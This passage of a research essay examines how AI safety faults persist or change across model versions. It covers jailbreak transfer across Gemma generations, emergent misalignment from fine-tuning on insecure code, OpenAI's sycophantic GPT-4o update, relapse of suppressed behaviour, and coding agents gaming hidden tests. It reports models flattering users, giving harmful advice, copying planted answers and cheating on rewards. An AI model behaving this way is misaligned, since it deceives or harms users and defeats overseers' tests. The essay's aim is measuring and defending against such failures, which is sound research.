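| Success rate for misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

All three runs on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are weak evidence. Of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, two separate the groups completely, so chance alone would produce such a split between two models one time in ten. The unmodified requests are better evidence that Gemma 3 was worse. About 45 of the 400 succeeded on Gemma 3 and about 21 on Gemma 2. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, but the comparison relies on one run per model and the same judge.

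Claude models from Anthropic show a similar reversal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three models on the two attack families that all three had faced. The attack success rate was 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 may have become less safe because it was the first Gemma to handle images, which required large changes to its architecture. Gemma 4 also handles images, so that can't be the whole explanation. A different mix of training data or a change in safety training could have had the same effect. The models also grew with each generation, and a more capable model may produce more harmful replies for a search to find.

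The attack success rate rose from 19 percent on Gemma 2 to 33.7 percent on Gemma 3, mostly because Gemma 3 refused less often. This suggests that capability was not the main cause. When the models did not refuse, about 42 percent of Gemma 2's replies were harmful, compared with about 49 percent of Gemma 3's. If that share had stayed at 42 percent, the success rate would still have risen to about 29 percent.

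The kinds of harm that attacks could produce also changed. Cybercrime was the weakest area of the first three generations, but almost no cybercrime attack worked on Gemma 4. Misinformation became a serious weakness in Gemma 3 and remained one in Gemma 4. A tester who relied on Gemma 3's record to test Gemma 4 would have found failures in misinformation but almost none in cybercrime.

Some single-category results varied widely between runs. In the three runs on Gemma 2, the search found 4, 29 and 18 successful cybercrime attacks out of 36. For copyright on Gemma 4, it found 1, 25 and 1. A tester who ran the search only once could easily have missed nearly all of the failures in these categories.

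### Why the transfer rate is not a survival rate

When Mitra replayed the archives on other generations, 4.7 to 7.9 percent of the attacks succeeded on Gemma 1, 4.5 to 6.7 percent on Gemma 3 and 1.4 to 2.8 percent on Gemma 4.

Attacks from Gemma 3's archives had a success rate of 2.4 percent on Gemma 4. That rate covers all the archived attacks, including the about two-thirds that had already failed on Gemma 3, so it is not the share of Gemma 3's successful attacks that still worked on Gemma 4.

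Let S be the share of an archive that succeeds on the model it was built for, and T the share that succeeds on another model. The attacks that succeed on both can't exceed T, so

survival rate ≤ T / S

From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, this gives an upper bound of 2.4/33.7, or about 7 percent. The true figure could be as low as 0, because some of the attacks that worked on Gemma 4 may have failed on Gemma 3. The 2.4 percent also has a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the upper bound is between 24 and 35 percent.

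A fresh search for attacks on Gemma 3 shows that the success rate rose from 19.0 percent on Gemma 2 to 33.7 percent. If Gemma 3's developers had only replayed the attacks found on Gemma 2, they would have measured a rate of at most 6.7 percent and wrongly concluded that the new model was much harder to attack.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes direct attacks, which the attacker builds using the target model, from transfer attacks, which the attacker builds using another model. Direct attacks succeeded 33.7 percent of the time on Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent of the time on Gemma 4, so Gemma 4 is less than three times safer by this measure. The 2.4 percent rate on Gemma 4 is for transfer attacks, and comparing it with the direct attack rate on Gemma 3 would make Gemma 4 look 14 times safer.

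### How counting non-refusals inflated transfer

The original version of the study counted every reply except a refusal as a successful attack. By that standard, 49 to 52 percent of the replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 1, 44 to 46 percent on Gemma 3 and 14 to 18 percent on Gemma 4. The judge labelled most of those replies harmless. For example, a model that misunderstands a disguised request may give a useless answer without refusing.

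The old standard inflated the success rate on a model's own archives by a factor of 2 to 3, but inflated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. Transfer was inflated more because the search favours attacks that draw harmful replies from the model it is attacking. About half of the non-refusals on Gemma 3's own archives were harmful, compared with only about 10 to 15 percent when Mitra replayed other archives on Gemma 3.

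This error would have changed the conclusion about whether old faults persist. Under the old standard, 45.5 percent of the attacks succeeded on Gemma 2, and 44 to 46 percent of replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3. Those figures are consistent with nearly every attack that succeeded on Gemma 2 also succeeding on Gemma 3. Under the corrected standard, at most about a third did. The four generations rank in the same order under both standards, so a developer who checked only the ranking would not have noticed the error.

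The corrected standard is closer to what matters but harder to apply reliably. Mitra had a larger model, with 70 billion weights, judge 52 of the replies again. The two judges agreed 96 percent of the time on whether a reply was a refusal. The smaller judge had labeled 46 replies harmful, and the larger one gave 34 of those (74 percent) the same label. Their agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, Mitra had chosen replies with high scores, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all the items have the same label.

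The judge's mistakes probably exaggerate how many attacks stop working. Because the search optimises the judge's score, it collects both harmful replies and replies wrongly scored as harmful. The judge may not repeat a mistake when a different model answers. If only 74 percent of Gemma 3's successes are real, S falls to about 25 percent and the upper bound on survival rises from 7 to about 10 percent. This adjustment is rough because the judge also makes mistakes on the replayed attacks.

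### Why standard prompts carry over better than tuned attacks

At most about 7 percent of the successful attacks on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4, whereas 61 percent of reliable jailbreaks carried over between the small models that Chang and colleagues trained separately on the same data. One reason for the gap is that successive generations of Gemma differ far more than those small models did. Another is that Chang and colleagues chose their prompts in advance, while Mitra's search tuned its attacks to one model.

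Suppose that two models each comply with 3 percent of a large set of prompts, and that their failures are unrelated. A search through 10,000 prompts on one model finds about 300 that work. An archive of those 300 works 100 percent of the time on that model but only 3 percent of the time on the other. The search tuned the archive to the first model's failures, so its prompts work on the second model no more often than any others from the set.

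The replayed attacks worked about half as often as unmodified requests on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and at a similar rate on Gemma 1. The comparison is rough because the archived attacks and the original 400 requests contain different mixes of harm.

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least, with or without the search. Because each model has its own usual failure rate, a developer can still compare versions using a fixed set of standard prompts, even if attacks tuned to the old version have stopped working.

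*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that an attack on one network's internal representations fails on a second network that gives the same output for every input but represents the inputs differently. In experiments with language models, attacks of this kind jailbroke the models they targeted but did not transfer. Mitra's attacks used ordinary text and the search used only the replies, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but it shows that even identical behaviour does not guarantee a shared fault.

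*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* linked transfer to similar internal representations and found that it also depends on the attack's strength on the original model. Ciphers transferred poorly in its experiments, and five of the six encoding options in Mitra's grid disguise the text. The archives may therefore contain an unusually large share of attacks that transfer poorly, and attacks in plain language might have transferred better.

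### Evidence that old attacks still work

Other researchers have found more carry-over. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) took attacks that people devised in a public competition and tried them on other models. Many still worked, which the paper interprets as a sign of shared vulnerabilities. People may invent more general attacks than an automated search does. But competitors can also reuse an idea that worked on one model against another, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) warns that this may have inflated the transfer it observed in another public competition.

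The definition of success also affects how often attacks carry over between models. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make unauthorized payments. It replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models, excluding a level where the agents' own instructions told them to comply. Only 83 attacks succeeded against any model. Of those, 43 succeeded against exactly one, and none succeeded against more than five. The agents' requests carried over far more readily than the forbidden payments did, much as non-refusals carried over between generations of Gemma.

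### Counting a population with births and deaths

A survival rate describes only the old faults, so testers also need to estimate how many new ones there are to find out how many faults a new version has. Ecologists have a similar problem with animal populations and use capture–recapture, in which they catch, mark and release animals, then see how many marked ones they catch later.

*A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) distinguishes closed populations, which stay the same throughout the study, from open ones, in which animals are born, die, arrive and leave. Suppose trappers mark 50 animals in a closed population and later catch 40, of which 20 have marks. The second catch includes 40 percent of the marked animals, so its 40 animals are presumably 40 percent of the population, which makes the total 100.

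Software engineers already use the closed version. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts that Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a separate capture and estimated how many defects all the inspectors had missed.

Jolly and Seber independently published models for open populations in 1965. In the Jolly–Seber model, the population N at the time of a survey is

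N = n × M / m

where n is the number of animals in the catch, m is the number of those that already had marks, and M is the number of marked animals still alive. The difficulty is that M is unknown, because a marked animal that the trappers fail to catch may be dead or may just have avoided the traps.

The University of Idaho's *WLF 448* (1996), course notes on wildlife ecology, works through an example with ground squirrels. In the third survey, trappers caught 169 squirrels, 37 of them already marked. Later surveys caught another 39 that had been marked before the third survey but not caught in it. Trappers released 164 squirrels after the third survey and saw only 54 of them, about a third, again. At that rate, the 39 represent about 118 marked squirrels that the third survey missed. Adding the 37 gives an estimated 155 marked squirrels (M) and a total population (N) of 169 × 155 / 37,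 or about 710.

The same calculation for the fourth survey gives 767 squirrels. About 72 percent of the earlier population, or 511 squirrels, had survived, so roughly 255 must have been new.

Red teams have an advantage over trappers because they don't have to wait for an old attack to turn up again. They can replay every one. No published study appears to have applied an open-population model to red-team findings, so the numbers in this example are invented:

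| Step | Result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Search the old version twice, independently | 50 faults and 40 faults, with 20 in both | 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 faults, of which 70 are known |
| Replay the 70 known faults on the new version | 28 still cause failures | Survival is 28/70 = 40%, so about 40 of the 100 old faults remain |
| Search the new version afresh | 30 faults, including 12 of the 28 known survivors | 30 × 28 / 12 = 70 faults in the new version |
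| Subtract the old faults from the total | | 70 − 40 = 30 new faults |

The number of working attacks fell by 60 percent in the replay, but the number of faults fell by only 30 percent. Testers have found 46 of the 70 faults in the new version, 28 through the replay and 18 more through the fresh search. The other 24 are undiscovered.

### Which assumptions red-teaming breaks

The calculation requires testers to recognise faults they have found before. Squirrels carry tags, but a fresh search for faults produces new prompts, so testers have to decide whether each one reveals an old fault or a new one. If they recognised only 6 of the 12 survivors, the estimate would double from 70 faults to 140, and the estimated number of new faults would rise from 30 to 100. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem, since an error in reading the genes creates a "ghost" animal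 that nobody catches again.

Poor matching can make closed-population estimates unreliable. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used closed-population methods to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from several incomplete logs. In one environment, when the records had exact identifiers, the study's 95 percent intervals contained the true number 95 percent of the time. When the study matched records by what the action had done, the intervals contained it only 40 percent of the time, and nothing in the results revealed the failure. Matching prompts by the kind of weakness they seem to exploit is probably no more reliable.

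The standard model also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Easy faults tend to turn up in both searches, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Attacks on language models vary greatly in strength, so this bias is likely to be large. The chance of finding a fault can also depend on the run. For example, the number of successful cybercrime attacks on Gemma 2 ranged from 4 to 29 across runs.

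Known and unknown faults must also survive at the same rate. Fewster notes that the same survival process must apply to all the animals, including those that nobody has caught. An AI developer who trains a model against known attacks deliberately violates this assumption. Suppose that the 30 undiscovered faults in the invented example survived at 80 percent instead of 40. Then 52 old faults would remain, and only 18 of the 70 would be new. The total would still be right, but testers would wrongly attribute 12 old faults to the upgrade.

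Testers could reduce this problem by withholding a random half of their findings from the developer. Replaying the withheld attacks would show how often faults persist when nobody trains against those particular attacks. The sample would still include only faults that were easy enough to find.

A simple population model also assumes that faults do not return after they disappear. *Demographics, reproduction, growth, and abundance of Jollyville Plateau salamanders (Eurycea tonkawae)* calls this the hardest assumption to meet for the salamanders it studied, because some leave a site temporarily. Some weaknesses in code-writing models likewise disappeared in one version and returned in the next, and the population model would count them as deaths followed by births.

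Mitra's data can't supply the missing numbers because the grid keeps only one attack per cell, so a cell with ten separate faults looks the same as a cell with one. An experiment to measure them would have to record every distinct success, repeat each search independently and set the rules for matching faults before testing the new version.

### Whether the attack method is easier to track

Attack methods avoid part of the matching problem, because a published method has a name and a procedure that testers can run again on any model. They also stay effective longer than individual prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models. Twenty of the attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more models.

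In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested a simple, previously published method of rephrasing requests on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, using 60 requests, in English and Hausa. An automated judge scored 84.4 percent of the rephrased requests as successful, compared with 60.0 percent of the direct ones, and the rate rose on all three models. The high rate for direct requests suggests that the models were not very strict about many of them, but the method still worked after its publication.

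Methods can also stop working. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tried four older methods on GPT-5.6 Sol using a benchmark of 50 harmful requests, and none succeeded on any of them. For two of the methods, OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model, so those two results don't show whether the model itself would have resisted. A newer method still succeeded sometimes, though much less often than on earlier models.

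An attack method can write different prompts for each model and succeed for different reasons, so its success on two versions doesn't establish that any particular fault survived. Testers therefore have good reason to rerun old methods on a new version and adapt them to it, but they can't assume that the number of faults a method found in the old version applies to the new one. The evidence for reusing individual prompts is weaker still when a search has tuned them to one model. Gemma 3 was less safe than the model the same company had produced a generation earlier, which also counts against treating the developer's process as what stays constant between versions.

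## Fine-tuning that changes far more than it was aimed at

Fine-tuning experiments are easier to interpret than commercial upgrades, because researchers choose the new training examples and start from a known checkpoint. Some of these experiments have shown that a few thousand examples on one narrow subject can make a model behave badly on many other subjects.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

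In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. They also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, though the examples contained nothing like this. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model.

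The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but 6 percent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code can't have been enough by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the purpose mattered because it gave the assistant a harmless reason to write insecure code.

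The second control now looks less convincing. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated it with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as a request for class materials, which resembled the training examples, 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 percent of GPT-4o's. In Nadaf's own runs on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the educational examples produced at least as much misalignment (4.5 to 8.0 percent) as the plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 percent). The stated educational purpose evidently prevents misalignment better in some models than in others, and in GPT-4.1 it partly changes which prompts trigger misalignment.

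Other narrow subjects have the same effect. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every field produced more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

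### The internal features that carry the change

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They measured 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 with large increases. They then tested whether each feature affected behaviour by adding it to the original model's activity and later subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity.

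Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. However, one shared fault does not fully describe these models, because those trained on different data misbehaved in different ways and no single feature reproduced any model's full pattern.

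Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on three kinds of bad advice, then ranked 368 of the attention heads (components that move information between words) in each resulting model by how much they contributed to the misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the top fives were random, the chance of any head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand.

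Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output from the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The random column is an average over ten sets of other heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
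| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but five heads clearly account for much of the misalignment in two of the models and less in the medical one.

Nadaf's experiments suggest that the cause partly exists before fine-tuning begins. Nadaf had the original Qwen model read the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the difference in internal activity and blocked them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions left them at 27.5 percent. However, blocking the derived directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples.

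Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found that single features could induce or reverse misalignment in four open models. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination in a public collection of pretraining text, which suggests that the features come from pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so some of the new failures were predictable from the old checkpoint.

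Misalignment from different datasets does not always have a common cause, though. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that when aligned training data led to misalignment, the corresponding features had almost nothing in common from one dataset to the next.

### How little retraining reverses it

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may have stopped the misalignment from spreading without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

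The speed of the reversal may also depend on superficial details. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

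A realigned model can also fail on prompts that resemble the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python text, the rate rose to 0.41 percent, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. Even a tester who knew to ask for Python formatting would need about 730 independent answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

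Mixing good and bad examples in the training data made misalignment hard to detect with the standard questions. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to those questions were misaligned, but with Python formatting the figure was 22.3 percent.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

Commercial updates can have unintended effects too. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

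The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

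OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and it later described that decision as "the wrong call".

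The user trial was weak evidence because it partly measured what the new reward encouraged. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well in a test that counts them, whether it earns them by being helpful or by flattering people. The separate tests of each change were not much better, since they could not reveal a fault that arose only from the combination. Adding up the faults found in each part of an update can therefore give too low a total.

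OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Of all the possible repairs, a rollback has the most predictable effect on the fault population, because restoring the old weights also restores the old faults. Findings from earlier tests of that checkpoint therefore applied again in full, as long as the system around it had not changed. Retraining the new model against sycophancy would have produced another checkpoint with unknown faults.

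### Safety training that leaves the cause in place

Fine-tuning can also make failures disappear while leaving much of what produced them in the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, a small model that was already old at the time. They found groups of weights that made toxic words more likely when active. They then trained the model on about 24,000 pairs of non-toxic and toxic text using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one text in each pair over the other.

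After training, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic weights had barely changed. Training had made small adjustments throughout the network that together steered its internal activity away from the patterns that used to trigger those weights. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text by making a small change to the weights, which returned toxicity to its original level.

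Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that this account was incomplete. In four models, including GPT-2 medium, quieting the most toxic neurons explained only 2.5 to 24 percent of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network, about half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it. An engineer trying to remove the cause of toxic output would therefore have trouble locating it.

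Preventing a model from learning something may be more durable than safety fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps. It contrasts this with work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Their 6.9-billion-weight models stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million words and word fragments of such material.

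### Whether suppressed behaviour comes back

After suppressing a behaviour, developers often keep training the model with no intention of reviving that behaviour. Much of the evidence on the effects of this later training comes from research on "unlearning", in which researchers train a model to forget particular material. *BLUR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning could partly reverse unlearning, especially when the fine-tuning text overlapped with the forgotten material.

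Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten information even when the new text is about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared new text about the same people and things as the forgotten text with new text that used the same sentence forms but discussed different people and things. Only the second kind brought back the forgotten information. A developer who checks only the topics in a new dataset could miss the risk.

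*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why unlearned answers can return. Unlearning can make the unwanted answers less likely while preserving the structure that produced them. Later training can strengthen that structure again if the new examples affect it more than they affect the alternative. The theory covers material learned in fine-tuning but does not cover material learned in pretraining.

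A relapse doesn't prove that the behaviour was there all along. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the extra training may itself teach the model some of what it is supposed to have forgotten. Further training can also make any model worse, including one that nobody had tried to fix. To separate these effects, researchers can give the original model the same extra training and calculate

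relapse due to the fix wearing off = (rise in the repaired model) − (rise in the original model)

If a bad habit rises from 10 to 20 percent in the repaired model and from 40 to 50 percent in the original, the result is zero, because both increases are 10 percentage points.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) made this comparison for models trained by various methods not to follow misleading hints. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the repaired Gemma models had lost between 19 and 45 percent of their improvement. But the original Gemma had also become more likely to follow hints, and once the researchers subtracted its increase, none of the remaining relapses could be distinguished from chance. Without that control, the results would have looked like strong evidence that suppressed faults return.

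The training method also matters. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by copying a planted wrong answer. The cheating rate was 70.3 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers reduced it to 5.9 percent. A new method, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering, reduced it to 2.0 percent.

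He and colleagues then trained the repaired models further, either on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples or on the data that had taught them to cheat. They report that supervised fine-tuning often left the cheating easy to reactivate, and that in most settings it returned least often with their own method. In a smaller Qwen model, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than their method against extensive retraining on the cheating data.

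One of their results shows that a low failure count can be misleading. Training the Qwen model directly against the bad examples cut cheating to 0.6 percent, the lowest rate of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7 percent of the questions with planted hints correctly. It had stopped copying the wrong answer because it had largely stopped answering such questions properly.

### One cause and hundreds of findings

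Nadaf demonstrates most clearly what this means for counting by adding the "reckless speaker" pattern to the original Qwen model at five strengths. The share of misaligned answers was 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, which would be 0, 3, 56, 198 and 454 failures in 1,000 answers. The weights stayed the same throughout, and only the number setting the pattern's strength changed.

A red team that logged each of those failures as a separate fault would conclude that the model had gained hundreds of new ones. Turning the number back down would appear to fix them all, so the ratio of new faults to fixes would have no clear meaning here.

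Suppression is more dangerous for the estimate than a sudden rise, because it looks like success. Suppose three causes produce 280, 15 and 5 of 300 findings. If a developer removes the first cause, the number of findings falls by 93 percent and the number of causes by a third. If the developer only suppresses it, findings fall by the same 93 percent, but all three causes remain. In both cases, a reliability growth model would estimate from the sharp drop in new findings that few faults were left, even if a change of format would bring most of the suppressed findings back.

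Grouping the findings by cause would help, as Chang, Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed for repairs. But testers who group prompts by topic would separate failures that share a cause, since training on insecure code can lead a model both to praise a dictator and to give bad medical advice.

### Whether an internal mechanism could link two versions

Researchers could also track faults across versions of a model by internal mechanism, meaning the features or components that produce a set of failures. A mechanism is closer to what engineers mean by a fault than a prompt or a class of weakness is. If researchers could find the same mechanism in two versions, they could count it as one fault, however many prompts revealed it.

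They can already do something like this for models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately on different bad advice, and found that their internal activity had shifted in nearly the same direction. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of the same kind. Models pretrained separately are harder to compare because each stores similar behaviour in its own layout, as the refusal directions of the 150 small models showed. Wang and colleagues also point out that their method benefited from brief fine-tuning, which left most of the model's internal patterns unchanged, and that longer training might require other tools.

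A mechanism would also have to explain most of the failures that testers attribute to it, and the known ones often do not. When Nadaf blocked the reckless pattern in a model that was already misaligned, only 36 percent of the misalignment disappeared. In Haseeb and Tahir's medical model, replacing the five heads removed about 41 percent. The remaining failures might come from other mechanisms or from parts of the same one that the researchers missed, and the count of causes depends on which is true. Rao and colleagues also found that internal signs earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment did not consistently match their models' behaviour.

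Researchers would then need to tell whether an edit had removed the mechanism behind a behaviour or only suppressed it. Nadaf proposes testing this by adding the unwanted pattern back in gradually increasing amounts and measuring how much it takes for the behaviour to return. If the edit removed the mechanism, that amount should be larger than it was before the edit. In one edited model, the behaviour returned at the same amount as in the unedited model, and about 97 percent of the pattern had re-formed in the part of the model that Nadaf had tried to clear. The test looks useful, but so far the evidence comes from one author's work on one model.

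Finding mechanisms that nobody is looking for is the hardest requirement, and the most important one for estimating undiscovered faults. Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. They could narrow 2.1 million features to a top hundred that included the toxic persona without using their misalignment tests, but they relied on the known behaviour to establish which features caused harm. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), which studied cases where training a model in one behaviour brings out another, has the same limitation. It eliminated the second behaviour completely by training against it beforehand, which worked only because the researchers knew what to expect.

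A forecast would be a good test of whether a mechanism is ready for this use. Researchers would measure the mechanism's strength in a new version of the model and predict how many of a withheld set of prompts the model would fail before running them. There is some reason to expect this to work, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment tests still detected no misalignment.

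Until such forecasts work across several real updates, mechanisms are better suited to explaining known failures than to counting unknown ones. The evidence for mechanisms gives some support to treating the pretraining run as a unit, since fine-tuning seems to strengthen patterns already in the model. But it supports carrying over only a possible cause, which may be dormant, rather than a number of failures. It also counts against treating the single prompt as a unit, because one cause can make hundreds of prompts start or stop failing together. The GPT-4o update is evidence against relying on the developer's process, since OpenAI's usual checks had no test for the behaviour that went wrong.

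## Reward flaws that become harmful only in more capable agents

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without changing its abilities much. An unchanged flaw in the training can also become harmful only once the model is capable enough to exploit it.

### Disposition, capability and opportunity

Harm of this kind requires a disposition, the capability to act on it successfully and an opportunity to try. For example, a coding agent might earn a reward when its changes to a program pass hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers usually build such exercises by copying a public project and resetting it to a date before its programmers fixed a bug. The agent may be disposed to raise its score by any method that works, but it can cheat this way only if it has the skill to find the official fix in the project's files and the developers left the fix there.

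If one ingredient is missing, testers see the agent try to repair the bug, and they can't tell from the result which ingredient it lacked. An upgrade can add the skill, and a new product can create the opportunity by giving the agent web access.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), "dangerous inputs" are situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Whether an input is dangerous depends partly on the AI, so a badly secured server that is harmless with one version may be dangerous with the next.

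### Why the curve flattens too early

A simple threshold model shows what this does to a count of faults. Suppose that flaw i does harm only in an agent whose capability C is at least c_i. The number of flaws that testers can see is then

V(C) = the number of flaws with c_i ≤ C

If they test one version for time t, the Goel–Okumoto curve becomes

m(t) = V(C)(1 − e^(−bt))

The curve flattens towards V(C), so an engineer who fits it will mistake V(C) for the total. The true total is not in the formula, and no amount of testing at that level of capability can reveal it.

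Say there are 100 flaws. Forty become harmful at capability 1, another 10 at capability 2, 30 at capability 3, and the last 20 only beyond that. Testers spend 30 weeks on each version with b = 0.1 per week, so they find about 95 percent of the visible flaws, and the developer fixes every flaw they find.

| Capability of the version | Visible flaws | Found and fixed | Left, according to the curve | Left in fact |
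|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 62 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 51 |
| 3 | 31 | 29 | 2 | 22 |

The number of flaws found drops from 38 in the first version to 11 in the second. Extending that trend would predict about 3 in the third version, but testers find 29. A developer who went straight from the first version to the third would face 42 visible flaws at once.

The example favors the growth model because it assumes that every repair works and retraining adds no flaws. The multi-release equation from the Tandem studies would fit these counts, but it would count the 30 flaws that appear at capability 3 as new faults from the latest upgrade. Those flaws were present all along, and the developer could have fixed them earlier if anyone had known where to look.

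The sharp cut-off is a simplification. If an agent's chance of success rises gradually with its skill, testers may see a few early failures. The curve is most misleading when the change is abrupt, so it matters how abrupt these changes are in practice.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks

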